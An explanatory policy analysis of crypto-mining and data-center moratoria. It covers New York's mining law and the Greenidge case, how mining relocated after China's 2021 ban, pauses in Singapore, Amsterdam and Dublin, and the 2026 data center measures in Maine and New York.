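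The mining law did not penalize the industry if the state's study was late. Miners who disliked the likely findings could wait for the moratorium to expire in November 2024, and the governor and DEC faced no penalty if the department assigned its staff to other work. A month before the expiry, Earthjustice's Elizabeth Moran urged Hochul to make sure DEC had the resources to finish the study, which suggests she thought staffing was part of the problem.

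If the freeze had stayed in force until DEC published its final study, the burden of delay would have shifted to the miners. They could still be waiting today, and opponents of mining would have had a reason to hope the study never ended. Hochul's 2026 order on data centers takes this approach.

Environmental groups changed their tone over the two years. On the day Hochul signed the law, Earthjustice said it should "set the standard for every other state". By October 2024 its lawyer Mandy DeRoche was complaining that mines had harmed communities "for too long, with little to no oversight". Both statements are fair, because New York was the first state to freeze any kind of crypto mining, but the freeze did not apply to the mines already in dispute.

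### The settlement

Greenidge appealed the parts of Dinolfo's ruling that favored the state, especially his holding that DEC could use the climate law to refuse a permit. The company and DEC settled in November 2025, before the appeal court ruled. The Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* records that Greenidge agreed to add emissions limits and reporting requirements to its application, and that DEC accepted that the limits would make the plant consistent with the climate law. The court dismissed the appeal in February 2026, so Dinolfo's ruling stands, but it doesn't bind other judges because it is a trial court decision.

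The new five-year permit would cut the plant's permitted emissions by 44% and its actual emissions by 25% by 2030, according to The Energy Mag's *Greenidge Renews Air Permit for New York Bitcoin Mine*. The figures differ because Greenidge had been emitting less than the roughly 582,500 tons a year that its 2016 permit allowed. If the 44% is measured from that limit, the new limit is about 326,000 tons, and a good part of the reduction is in emissions the plant was not producing.

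In March 2022, three months before the denial, Greenidge offered a binding 40% cut from its permitted emissions level by the end of 2025 and a plant with no carbon emissions by 2035. DEC rejected the offer as not serious enough. The settlement, reached after three more years of litigation, got DEC a slightly deeper cut, with a deadline five years later than the one Greenidge had proposed. The state also won a court ruling that it has the power to refuse such permits, which may prove more valuable than the emissions cut.

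Greenidge's president, Dale Irwin, called the permit "tough" and "fair". The power producers' trade group, IPPNY (2025), welcomed the permit, arguing that New York needs such plants to keep the grid reliable until cleaner ones can do so. Greenidge accounts for about a tenth of its rural county's tax base. Opponents were dismayed. Sierra Club's *DEC Approves Seneca Lake Bitcoin Mining Permit, Hochul's Environmental Backsliding Detailed* (2025) grouped the decision with the governor's delay of a program to charge polluters for their emissions.

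### From Greenidge to Vulcan

In the first half of 2026, Greenidge spent about 1.7 times a Bitcoin's value to mine each one, up from 0.7 times a year earlier, according to *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers* (Mantius, 2026). On July 20, 2026, Greenidge announced that it was changing its name to Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and looking for new investors to help it move into AI.

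According to Mantius, the investors wanted access to New York's grid. The company had asked to draw 260 megawatts from it, and the grid operator had approved 60. The plant had sold power to the grid, but at that scale the site would become a large buyer.

The outstanding 200 megawatts are four times the threshold in the data center order that Hochul had signed earlier that month. DEC would not tell WRVO whether the order covered the project, and said only that it had received no application for a change of use (*Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*). Lisa Perfetto of Earthjustice saw little difference between crypto mining and data centers. For neighbors worried about noise, water and emissions, she has a point, since both businesses run heat-producing computers all day. But New York had regulated them under separate measures, so a company that switched from one to the other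 could face different rules.

By November the immediate plan was much smaller. Vulcan told investors it was designing a possible 14-megawatt AI facility to replace existing equipment at the site, according to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026), a local news report. Vulcan had no binding construction commitments and still needed customers, money and approvals. A 14-megawatt project would be well under the state's threshold.

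Meanwhile, most of the mine's computers could be gone by the end of January 2027. On December 3, 2026, Vulcan's subsidiary settled a contract dispute with a customer whose machines it hosted and agreed to try to remove 17,090 of them from the site by January 29, according to Basis Desk's *Greenidge Settles Mining Hosting Arbitration for $2.8M* (2026), a machine-written summary of a securities filing. WRVO had counted just over 20,000 computers there in July.

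## Where do mines and data centers go when one place pauses them?

The mine that inspired New York's moratorium stayed in the state throughout, but this is little evidence about whether moratoria drive an industry away, because the law did not apply to that mine. China provides much better evidence. In early 2021 it had more Bitcoin mining than any other country, and it banned all of it within about a month. Unlike a moratorium, the ban was meant to be permanent, but it forced a whole industry to decide quickly where to go, and researchers could follow the machines through trade, electricity and mining records.

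### China's 2021 ban

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's cabinet promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining and trading. Four provinces, Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia, had nearly 90% of the country's mining. By June 18, all four had ordered mines to close or told utilities to cut off power to them, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026), a National University of Singapore study.

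The usual measure of mining is the hash rate, the number of guesses per second that a network's machines make. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts Bitcoin's low point at 57.47 exahashes per second on June 27, 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). By December 21 the rate was back to 193.64, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.11. So the network took about six months to recover from the largest closure in its history.

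A single day's figure exaggerates the fall in hash rate, because analysts infer the rate from how quickly the network finds new blocks, which depends partly on luck. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) reports a drop of 45% between May and the start of July. China's estimated share before the crackdown was 44%.

In the Cambridge data, China's share of the world's hash rate fell to zero in July and August 2021. The United States' share rose from 10.55% in January 2021 to 35.4% in August and 37.84% in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share reached 18.1% in August 2021. The ban did not cause all of this. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reported in July 2021 that China's share was already declining sharply before the crackdown. American mining had been growing faster than the network since at least January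 2021.

Bitcoin's fixed payout also helped the network recover. When 45% of the machines stopped, each one still running earned almost twice as many coins, so even a Texas miner who had never owned a machine in China had good reason to buy more. The recovery therefore combined machines moved out of China with new machines shipped directly to other countries.

Many miners moved their machines out of China. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of mining machines crossing the border, and Kazakh miners overwhelmed by calls from owners looking for somewhere to plug them in. The machines were awkward to move because they break easily if shaken, and there were not enough places to put them, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’* (2021). Compute North, an American company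 that housed other people's machines, was developing five new sites to keep up with demand.

George and colleagues found in customs records that, after the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose 30% relative to similar products such as scanners and keyboards. The increase went mainly to the United States, where imports of mining machines rose 58% on the same kind of comparison. Most of the equipment went to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia, where miners in a hurry could use existing power contracts, buildings and technicians.

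### How anyone knows where the mines are

Nobody has a register of the world's Bitcoin mines. Most miners join pools, which combine their computing power and share the winnings, and a pool can see the internet address of each miner that connects. Cambridge mapped mining using location totals from four pools that together had about 44% of world mining in October 2021. The map is accurate if those pools are typical of the rest and if miners' internet addresses show where they are.

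Two accidental tests suggest the method worked reasonably well. The 45% fall in the network's hash rate almost matched China's 44% share in the pool data. When Kazakhstan shut down its internet in January 2022, the hash rate immediately dropped by 15%, close to the country's 18% share in the August 2021 data.

The method is weakest when miners have a reason to hide. In September 2021, China's share jumped from zero to 22.29%, and nobody could have built that many mines in a month. The Cambridge researchers think that many Chinese miners had kept operating in secret and sent their traffic through foreign servers, then felt safe enough by September to use Chinese ones. Miners prefer nearby servers because a delay of even a fraction of a second can lose them a reward. The data also put Germany at 3.06% and Ireland at 1.97% of world mining, although neither has any known mines of that size.

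The July and August map therefore probably overstates other countries' shares, and some of the apparent move to America may have been Chinese miners using foreign servers. But using foreign servers cannot disguise the hash rate of the whole network. That fell by 45%, so few Chinese machines could have kept running throughout, and many of the hidden miners had probably switched off in June and restarted over the summer.

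Crypto mining has continued covertly in China. The country had about 14% of world mining in late 2025, according to an industry map reported by Bitcoin News, a trade site. If that is right, China was still the third-largest mining country more than four years after its ban.

### Less electricity, but dirtier

George and colleagues compared four Chinese mining provinces with others before and after the ban in May 2021. They found that the ban cut electricity consumption by about 1,170 gigawatt-hours a month, or 5%, in each of the four, which together came to 0.59% of China's electricity. Consumption rose by about 416 gigawatt-hours a month in each of the five American states with the most mining. Their analysis of both countries together found that relocation cancelled out 31% of the electricity saving and 37% of the saving in fossil-fuel generation.

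The hash rate recovered fully even though only a third of the electricity use moved, partly because newer machines make more guesses with the same power. The calculation also covers only China and the United States, so it leaves out any growth in Kazakhstan. Chinese miners who restarted with off-grid hydropower would not appear in the electricity statistics, which would make the ban look more effective than it was.

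Estimates of the ban's effect on carbon emissions vary with the method used. De Vries and colleagues combined the Cambridge map with each country's average electricity mix and estimated that renewables' share of Bitcoin's power fell from 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021, while its emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by 17%. Miners had lost the cheap summer hydropower of Sichuan and Yunnan, and many had moved to Kazakhstan, which burns coal in inefficient plants. *Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint Revisited* (2023) notes that CoinShares, a crypto investment firm, thought the effect was milder and that the main change was the end of the seasonal swing in emissions.

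The electricity data suggest that the ban reduced total emissions from mining, even if the remaining mining was somewhat dirtier per unit of power. Yunnan gets more than 80% of its electricity from renewables, yet its fossil generation fell after the ban. Mines there had been using hydropower that other customers could have used, so they were never as clean as the average mix would suggest. American emissions rose mainly because old coal plants in mining states ran 1.8 hours more a day.

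Some models assume a worse outcome, in which all the banned mining moves elsewhere. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) calculates the effect of a ban by spreading a country's entire hash rate among all other countries in proportion to their existing shares. This describes fairly well what happened to Bitcoin's hash rate after 2021, but not what happened to electricity use.

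### Did miners leave New York?

New York's share of American mining fell by about half before the legislature passed the state's mining moratorium in spring 2022. In October 2021, New York led the country with 19.9%, according to Foundry mining pool figures reported in Fortune (2021). By the end of December its share was 9.77%, according to Cambridge, behind Georgia (30.76%), Texas and Kentucky.

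The first version of the bill dates from May 2021, so it may have made some companies wary. But Georgia also had its own attractions, as Advisor Perspectives' *America's Bitcoin Miners See Georgia as the New U.S. Hot Spot* (2022) explains. Miners there could see power prices a day ahead and cut back before a spike, and they could offset emissions through a solar program. A group that included Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, was sending another 56,000 machines to the state.

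A state's share of mining can shrink even if it keeps all its machines. American mining grew by about two-thirds between August 2021 and January 2022, so if New York's share had halved, the state's total would have fallen by only about a fifth. That estimate is uncertain because the Foundry mining pool handled about 17% of the world's hash rate and included few of the big Texas mines.

There seems to be no comparable figure for the period after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in November 2022. The Cambridge state data are a snapshot from December 2021, and New York does not make mines report their power use. The remaining evidence comes from individual firms, which mostly kept their existing sites and added new ones elsewhere.

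By October 2021, Greenidge was looking at sites in Texas and South Carolina with more than 3,000 megawatts of potential capacity and had ordered 22,500 machines for them (S&P Global (2021)). Its chief executive said he wanted the flexibility of several locations, and the company kept mining at Seneca Lake. Digihost bought a site in Alabama in 2022, then completed its purchase of the North Tonawanda gas plant in February 2023, less than three months after the moratorium began. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miner Digihost Completes Controversial Power Plant Acquisition* (2023) reports that Digihost paid cash for the plant and had announced the deal almost two years earlier.

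The law also took effect at nearly the worst time in years for mining. Bitcoin's price had fallen from a peak of almost $69,000 in November 2021 to about $16,000 when Hochul signed, and electricity had become more expensive. Compute North, which had been building sites for Chinese machines a year earlier, filed for bankruptcy in September 2022. Georgia, the country's leading mining state, had no moratorium, but that month The Block's *Compass Mining hosting partner sites shut down in Georgia* (2022) reported that two mines there had closed after their power costs jumped 50%. Compass sent the machines to Texas.

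To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would need to compare New York's gas-fired mines with the state's grid-connected mines, which the law did not cover, and with gas-fired mines in states such as Pennsylvania. All of them faced the same Bitcoin price, so a gap in power use that opened after November 2022 would be good evidence that the law mattered, but the data on the mines' power use is missing.

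The law let existing mines continue, so any effect would have been to keep miners from converting more plants. De Vries and colleagues mention environmentalists' warning that miners could revive 30 fossil-fuel plants in New York. In 2024, Earthjustice listed only two gas-fired mines, though the weak market may explain why there were so few.

### Singapore and Johor

Singapore's pause on data centers is an example of relocation across a border about a kilometer wide. In 2019, the government told the industry that it would stop releasing state land for data centers and would stop companies from developing them on state land they already held. It didn't need a special statute because it owned the land. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to a parliamentary question, the government had approved 14 centers with 768 megawatts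 of computing capacity in five years, up from 307 megawatts in the previous five.

By January 2022 the government had finished its review and said it would be more selective, according to the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), which reported more than 70 centers totaling about 1,000 megawatts. The government replaced the pause with a competition in which companies submit proposals and it allocates a fixed amount of capacity to the best ones.

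Singapore replaced its moratorium with a rationing system that allows much less data center capacity than companies want. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023) announced that four operators had won about 80 megawatts in total in the first round, in July 2023. In the second round, four companies won 50 megawatts each from a field of more than 20 proposals, according to the board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre*. The board's *Launch of second data centre call for application* required winners to get at least half their power from approved green sources, such as low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels on the buildings.

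Even so, Singapore's capacity had passed 1,400 megawatts by February 2026 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity*, 2026). The 80 megawatts awarded in 2023 explains only a small part of that increase. Most of the rest probably came from projects approved before 2019, though the two ministries may also count capacity differently.

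Much of the growth that Singapore turned away seems to have gone to Johor, the Malaysian state across the causeway. Johor has attracted $35 billion in data center investment since Singapore's moratorium, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). The clearest case is GDS, a Shanghai company. It began its first Malaysian project, a 54-megawatt site in Johor, in 2021, during Singapore's pause, and was later developing eight more buildings there with 168 megawatts, as Mingtiandi's *Singapore Picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in Data Centre Pilot Programme* reports. In 2023 GDS was also one of the four winners in Singapore's pilot programme, but it put most of its capacity in Johor, which had more room.

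The pause's contribution to the boom is harder to estimate. Johor has cheaper land and power than Singapore, so it would have drawn some projects anyway. Most of the investment in Johor came after the pause ended, during the worldwide rush to build for AI. But by then Singapore was allocating so little capacity that the formal end of the pause made little difference to a company that needed hundreds of megawatts.

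Johor now has some of the worries that Singapore had in 2019. Data centers could account for about 40% of its electricity demand by 2035, according to a Wood Mackenzie forecast cited in *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026). EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* reports that the state's 19 operating centers asked for 73 million liters of water a day and got permission for 21 million. In 2026 residents held Malaysia's first protests against a data center. Builders have not been put off so far, and Malaysia leads a regional pipeline of 6 gigawatts, according to *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026).

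### Amsterdam and Dublin

Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers in July 2019. Both used a provision of Dutch planning law that lets a municipality freeze a kind of building for a year while it rewrites its rules, and both allowed building again in 2020. Amsterdam's new policy confined data centers to a few designated areas, set efficiency standards and capped growth at 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) through 2030.

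Because the two municipalities acted together, a developer could not avoid the freeze by moving a few kilometers. Developers of larger projects still looked farther away. Meta planned a huge site in Zeewolde, about 50 kilometers east of Amsterdam, and political opposition to it helped persuade the national government to impose its own nine-month pause in February 2022. That pause covered data centers of more than 10 hectares that used at least 70 megawatts. Within five years of Amsterdam's one-year local pause, a permanent rule barred centers of that size everywhere in the country except two areas in the north, where Microsoft and Google already had theirs.

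Dublin had an effective freeze on new data center connections without a formal moratorium from a legislature or planning authority. In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to favor applicants that were outside congested areas, could supply their own power or could cut their demand when asked. EirGrid, the state-owned transmission company, then indicated that it did not expect to connect any new data centers in the Dublin region until about 2028.

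Ireland's data centers kept growing during its pause. They used 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024, according to its statistics office. The 2024 figure is about 7 terawatt-hours, or an average draw of nearly 800 megawatts. Companies that already had connection agreements were still filling their buildings with servers, as in Singapore. Some developers without agreements asked for gas connections to generate their own power.

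In December 2025 the regulator replaced this arrangement with a national policy. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its requested capacity. After a transition period, it must also cover 80% of its annual electricity use with new Irish renewable power. The policy allows building near Dublin again, but makes it much more expensive.

Neither city has data comparable to the Chinese customs data, so it is hard to tell how much building moved elsewhere because of either pause. Both remained among Europe's main data center hubs. Internet exchanges, cloud regions and customers were already there, and companies that wanted to be near them could not do so by building in a cheaper town.

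### What makes an industry mobile

The most obvious factor is the cost of moving equipment. A Bitcoin miner can move machines by truck, and many mines are built inside shipping containers because their owners think they may have to move. An AI data center's expensive chips are also easy to ship, but its heavy cooling, power equipment and fiber connections stay behind. TheEnergyMag's *Digihost Repurposes Alabama Bitcoin Mine for HPC and AI Hosting* (2025) gives an idea of the difference. Digihost expected to spend $440 million, or $8 million per megawatt, and about two years turning its Alabama mine into a 55-megawatt AI site.

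Owners can also switch equipment to other work without moving it. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using proof-of-work mining on September 15, 2022, its miners had to find another use for their machines. George and colleagues found that about 30% of the lost computing power reappeared almost immediately on other coins. Ethereum miners had used graphics chips, which are similar to the chips that run AI, whereas Bitcoin machines can do only one kind of calculation.

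Cheap power attracts all of these industries, but it matters most to Bitcoin miners because they have little else to pay for once they own the machines. That is why Compass could move machines from Georgia to Texas over one utility's prices.

Facilities that need to be near their users can't move as far. Californians could buy into Palo Verde in Arizona but not into a plant in France, and a trading firm's servers have to be close to the exchange. A Bitcoin mine, by contrast, can be anywhere with an internet connection.

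How quickly an industry can reappear elsewhere depends on construction time. Chinese miners were largely running again in other countries within six months because others had already built sites there or could build them quickly. Data centers take a year or more to build and reactors often take over a decade, so a pause on either sets the owner back years even if another place is willing to host the project.

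Moving also requires a place that will accept the mines or data centers, and hosts sometimes change their minds. After mines arrived in Kazakhstan, the country had power cuts, raised taxes and cracked down on unregistered miners, and its share of world mining fell from 18.1% to 13.22% by January 2022. Johor still wants data centers but has begun to ration their water. The Dutch government closed most of the country to the largest data centers. Restrictions seem to follow an industry to its new locations after a year or more, which slows the industry without stopping it.

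| | Moving the equipment | Need to be near users | Time to build elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Practically impossible | Within reach of power lines | Often more than 10 years |
| AI serving | Chips move, buildings don't | Some | One to several years |
| AI training | Chips move, buildings don't | Almost none | One to several years |
| Bitcoin mines | Easy, with some breakage | None | Months |

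Training an AI model means running thousands of chips together for weeks or months with no users waiting for a response, so the developer can choose a site almost entirely for its power, land and permits. Serving a finished model to users is more tied to place, because some customers must legally keep their data in the country and delay disrupts spoken conversation. But a chatbot takes seconds to write a long answer, while a signal crosses an ocean and returns in perhaps a tenth of a second, so much of this work can also be done far away. Companies with several data centers can shift it between them without moving any hardware.

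A running AI data center is much harder to move than a Bitcoin mine. But most moratoria apply to centers that have not been built, when the developer has little more than an option on some land and a place in the queue for power. At that stage, an AI training project can move nearly as easily as a Bitcoin mine, so a state that pauses construction does so when developers can most easily leave.

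## What do the data center moratoria of 2026 stop?

In 2026, legislators in Maine and New York voted to freeze new data centers. Maine's bill, LD 307, failed in April when Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, but Governor Kathy Hochul has not signed it. On July 14 she instead issued Executive Order 62, the only one of the three measures in force.

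| | Maine's LD 307 | New York's Act | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | More than 20 megawatts | 20 megawatts or more | 50 megawatts or more |
| Approvals frozen | State and local | All approvals from the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) | DEC's discretionary permits |
| What ends it | The calendar, in November 2027 | The calendar, one year after it takes effect | The state's final study and findings |
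| Main exemptions | None for the project in Jay | Renewals, modifications, projects under construction | Applications complete by July 14; research, education, medical care, manufacturing |
| Who studies | A new Data Center Coordination Council | DEC, within 18 months | Department of Public Service (DPS), no deadline |
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed | Passed, unsigned | In force |

### A bill that failed over one mill

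Maine's LD 307 would have frozen the most. It would have barred the state, its towns, and its quasi-public agencies from approving any data center above the threshold until November 2027, while the new council studied how such projects affect the state. Because the freeze covered local approvals, a developer could not have avoided it by finding a willing town.

One town, Jay, was willing to host a data center, which a developer wanted to build in the former Androscoggin paper mill. *New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Carter Ledyard & Milburn, 2026) puts the project at $550 million. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all asked for an exemption, and Governor Mills backed them, but legislators voted it down. She vetoed the bill on April 24, writing in her veto letter that she "would have signed this bill if it had included" the exemption (Mills, 2026). She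 also called a moratorium "appropriate", given what massive data centers had done to the environment and electricity rates in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

The bill had passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, with nearly all Democrats in favor. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that these votes were well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. With the same members voting, an override would have needed 94 votes in the House and 23 in the Senate.

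California's legislators faced a similar request in 1978, when the Sundesert nuclear project asked for an exemption from the state's new law. They refused, and the plant was never built, but the moratorium survived. Maine's legislators also refused, and their moratorium failed because the governor wanted the project more than the freeze. A named exemption in LD 307 would have let only one data center proceed.

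### What New York's Act would freeze

New York's legislators also began with a tougher proposal. *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction* (French, 2026) describes a February bill that would have frozen state and local approvals for three years. By June the freeze had shrunk to one year and applied only to state permits. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the result a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

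New York's Assembly passed the moratorium 102 to 39. Reports of the Senate vote differ. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives 44 to 16, and TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives 43 to 17. By either count, more than two-thirds of each house's full membership voted for it, so New York's legislators, unlike Maine's, had enough votes on paper to override a veto.

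The New York State Senate's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) would bar DEC from issuing any permit, certificate, registration or license to a data center with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more for one year after the law takes effect. Owners could still modify or renew existing approvals, and the freeze would not apply to a center whose construction began on or before the day the law took effect. The law takes effect the day Hochul signs it, so the longer she waits, the more developers can start construction in time to be exempt.

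The bill would give hospitals and colleges no general exemption. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) lists one, but the bill's definition excludes only manufacturing and research facilities that a public research institution controls.

DEC would have 18 months to finish its environmental report, but the freeze would end after 12. Even if the department finished on time, it could approve large data centers for six months before publishing its findings on them. New York's 2022 mining law made the study due a year before the freeze ended, though DEC missed the deadline.

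The gap would do less damage here because the Act contains permanent rules that don't wait for the report. Electric and water utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge that class the full cost of serving it. A large center could get a DEC permit only three months or more after a developer-funded public hearing in the host community. Starting in 2030, centers of five megawatts or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources, rising to two-thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. The Act would also set wage standards for construction, require American steel, and make large new centers pay for things like heat pumps and drinking water systems in their host towns.

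For most developers these rules would matter far more than a year's delay. But utilities would have until June 2030 to put the new rates fully into effect, so a center that got its permits soon after the pause might pay the old rates for a while.

### What Executive Order 62 holds up

Hochul's order works only through DEC. The agency's staff must hold "in abeyance" new and unfinished applications to build or expand a data center of 50 megawatts or more, which means they stop processing the applications without rejecting them.

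New York's pause applies only to discretionary permits, which officials grant or deny after weighing a project's effects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits as examples. Ministerial approvals, which officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed requirements, continue as before. According to Davis Polk, these include registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for water discharges. A center drawing hundreds of megawatts could therefore avoid the pause in principle, but a site that large usually has enough diesel backup generators to need a full air permit.

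Applications that DEC had judged complete before July 14 are also exempt. An application is complete when the department has everything it needs to review it, and under New York's permit procedures that starts a deadline for a decision. A governor can tell her staff to wait, but she can't cancel a deadline set by statute, which is probably why Hochul exempted these applications. If two developers applied on the same day, one could be exempt and the other not because DEC had asked the second for another document.

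Before judging an application complete, DEC may also require the applicant to state in writing whether the project is a data center (Kosek and Lee 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). So a developer cannot avoid the moratorium by describing the building as a warehouse.

Hochul's order explicitly excludes local permits. The governor has authority over DEC but not over town boards, whose power over land comes from the legislature. A project of any size can go ahead if it needs only zoning approval and a building permit.

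The order names Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that shares powerful computers for AI research, among the exempt facilities. The governor was therefore probably not trying to hold back the technology.

Hochul's order treats buildings on the same or neighboring sites as one data center, so a developer can't avoid the 50-megawatt threshold by putting two 40-megawatt halls side by side. It is less clear which power use counts toward the threshold. Carter Ledyard & Milburn quote the definition as covering a facility that houses servers and other equipment "which" consume 50 megawatts or more. Read literally, that counts the equipment's consumption but not the cooling. DLA Piper reads it as the consumption of the whole facility, which is the more natural way to size a data center.

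Developers of projects between 20 and 50 megawatts can apply today, but Foley & Lardner warns that the legislature's lower threshold could still cover those projects if Hochul and the legislators reach a deal.

### Does the order end after a year?

Reports differ on when the order ends. Izaguirre (2026), in *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, reported a pause of "up to a year", and Carter Ledyard & Milburn give July 14, 2027 as the outer limit. According to Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the year comes from Hochul's press release, which promised a moratorium of up to one year, but the order itself sets no deadline for the study. Davis Wright Tremaine and Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026) also read the order as setting no deadline.

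The order's text binds DEC, so the freeze ends when DPS submits its final GEIS and accompanying findings, whether before or after July 2027. The one-year figure is a target. Kosek and Lee also call it a target, although elsewhere in the same alert they write that the study must be ready within 12 months. They may have meant a separate report on water withdrawals, which DEC does owe within 12 months. Hochul could also amend or withdraw the order at any time.

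Her press release raised a second ambiguity. Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium* (2026) quotes it as promising to lift the moratorium "once the State finalizes these standards". But if DPS completes its study before any agency has written those standards, the freeze still ends.

A year would be fast by New York's recent record. DEC's crypto mining study took 15 months to go from the close of comments on its scope to a draft. Comments on the scope of the data center study closed on November 4, 2026. At DEC's pace, a draft would appear in February 2028, seven months after Hochul's target for finishing the whole process, though DPS is a different agency and may move faster to meet the governor's promise.

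### What New York kept from its mining law

The order and the mining law both withhold DEC permits, place no restrictions on towns, and pair the freeze with a generic study of the whole industry. Anna Kelles, who sponsored the mining law in the Assembly, is among the legislators pressing Hochul over the data center study.

The most important change is that the order makes data center developers who need a DEC permit wait until the study is finished, whereas the mining law made miners wait only until a fixed date. The Act would return to a fixed date.

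New York's mining law covered mines according to the source of their power, while both the order and the Act cover sites according to how much power they can use. This suits the new concern about the grid. By May 2026, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers, more than 8 gigawatts of which joined the queue in 2025.

Hochul's order is harder than the mining law on companies that applied early. The mining law spared anyone who had filed before it took effect, but the order took effect the day she signed it and does not spare applicants just because they had already filed. The order is less clear about existing sites. The mining law allowed renewals only for mines that did not grow. The order freezes expansions and does not mention renewals, according to Kosek and Lee, who advise companies with construction under way to ask DEC for its view. The Act would exempt every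 renewal and modification, with no limit on growth, so an existing center might be able to expand under an amended permit.

### The fight over the study

The change in the condition for lifting the freeze has reversed the politics of the study. Earthjustice wanted DEC to finish its mining study quickly so that the legislature could act before the freeze expired. In the autumn of 2026, its allies rallied in Albany to demand a slower data center study, because a fast one would now end the freeze sooner.

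On September 18, DPS released a draft scope of what the study would examine and gave the public 30 days to comment. Kelles, Senator Liz Krueger and 54 other legislators asked for 120 days and five public hearings, roughly what the Act would require of DEC, and got two more weeks. They said in a statement, which the New York State Senate published in October, that the study cannot include anything missing from the final scope.

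Critics object to the draft scope as well as the speed. readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026) reports that 24 groups, including Earthjustice, complained in a letter that the draft scope deals mainly with how data centers connect to the grid. They want it to cover energy bills, air, water, climate and noise too, and they want the environmental and health departments to take part. Hochul's order already requires the study to assess energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the burden on disadvantaged communities, so the critics are partly asking DPS to follow the order.

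Part of the trouble comes from the choice of agency. Hochul gave the study to DPS, which already had an open proceeding on connecting large power users, with a technical conference due by the end of 2026 and a white paper by February 12, 2027. That was sensible if electricity costs were the main concern, because DEC's draft study of mining had disappointed environmental groups by leaving out the effect on household rates, and DPS knows far more than DEC about rates. But DPS knows less about wetlands and noise. readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026) reports that presenters at the October 28 technical conference assumed fossil fuels would power new data centers until 2035 or 2040. Earthjustice has asked for another conference on renewable power.

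Some opponents suspect that Hochul wants a thin study. Climate Families NY's *Gov. Hochul* accuses her of hurrying a "shoddy environmental review that would end the moratorium". The page was a campaign group's call to a rally, but the risk is real enough, because the governor appoints the head of DPS and also decides, in effect, when the study is good enough to end the freeze. The order sets no minimum standard for the study beyond New York's ordinary environmental review law.

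At the rally on December 2, campaigners asked Hochul to sign the Act. It had not yet reached her desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026), so she had not signed it, vetoed it or agreed on amendments with the legislature. In July, her staff had told Axios that the order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature went on (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). She may sign the Act in exchange for changes. Carter Ledyard & Milburn compare the situation to congestion pricing in New York City, which Hochul let go ahead in January 2025 after cutting the toll from $15 to $9.

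### Oregon, Virginia and the towns

Oregon soon followed New York, beginning its own permit pause in October 2026. A proposal in Virginia, which has the most data centers of any state, would freeze new ones for three years. A state law would matter more there than elsewhere because Virginia localities cannot impose moratoria under general zoning law.

Local governments have moved much faster than states. By one count, they had adopted more than 530 laws on data centers by August 2026. Seattle became the largest American city with a moratorium on June 9, when it approved a one-year pause on projects of 20 megawatts or more. A week earlier, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, a small city outside Los Angeles, voted to ban data centers with no end date.

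Melissa Birchard of the Georgetown Climate Center sorts moratoria by their goals. By that approach, Monterey Park's measure is meant to prevent a local harm, since its voters asked for no study and only wanted the buildings kept out. Maine's bill, New York's Act and Hochul's order are pauses for study, although the Act would also set many of the rules before the study was done. Unlike the national proposals in Congress, none of these three aims to hold back AI as a technology.

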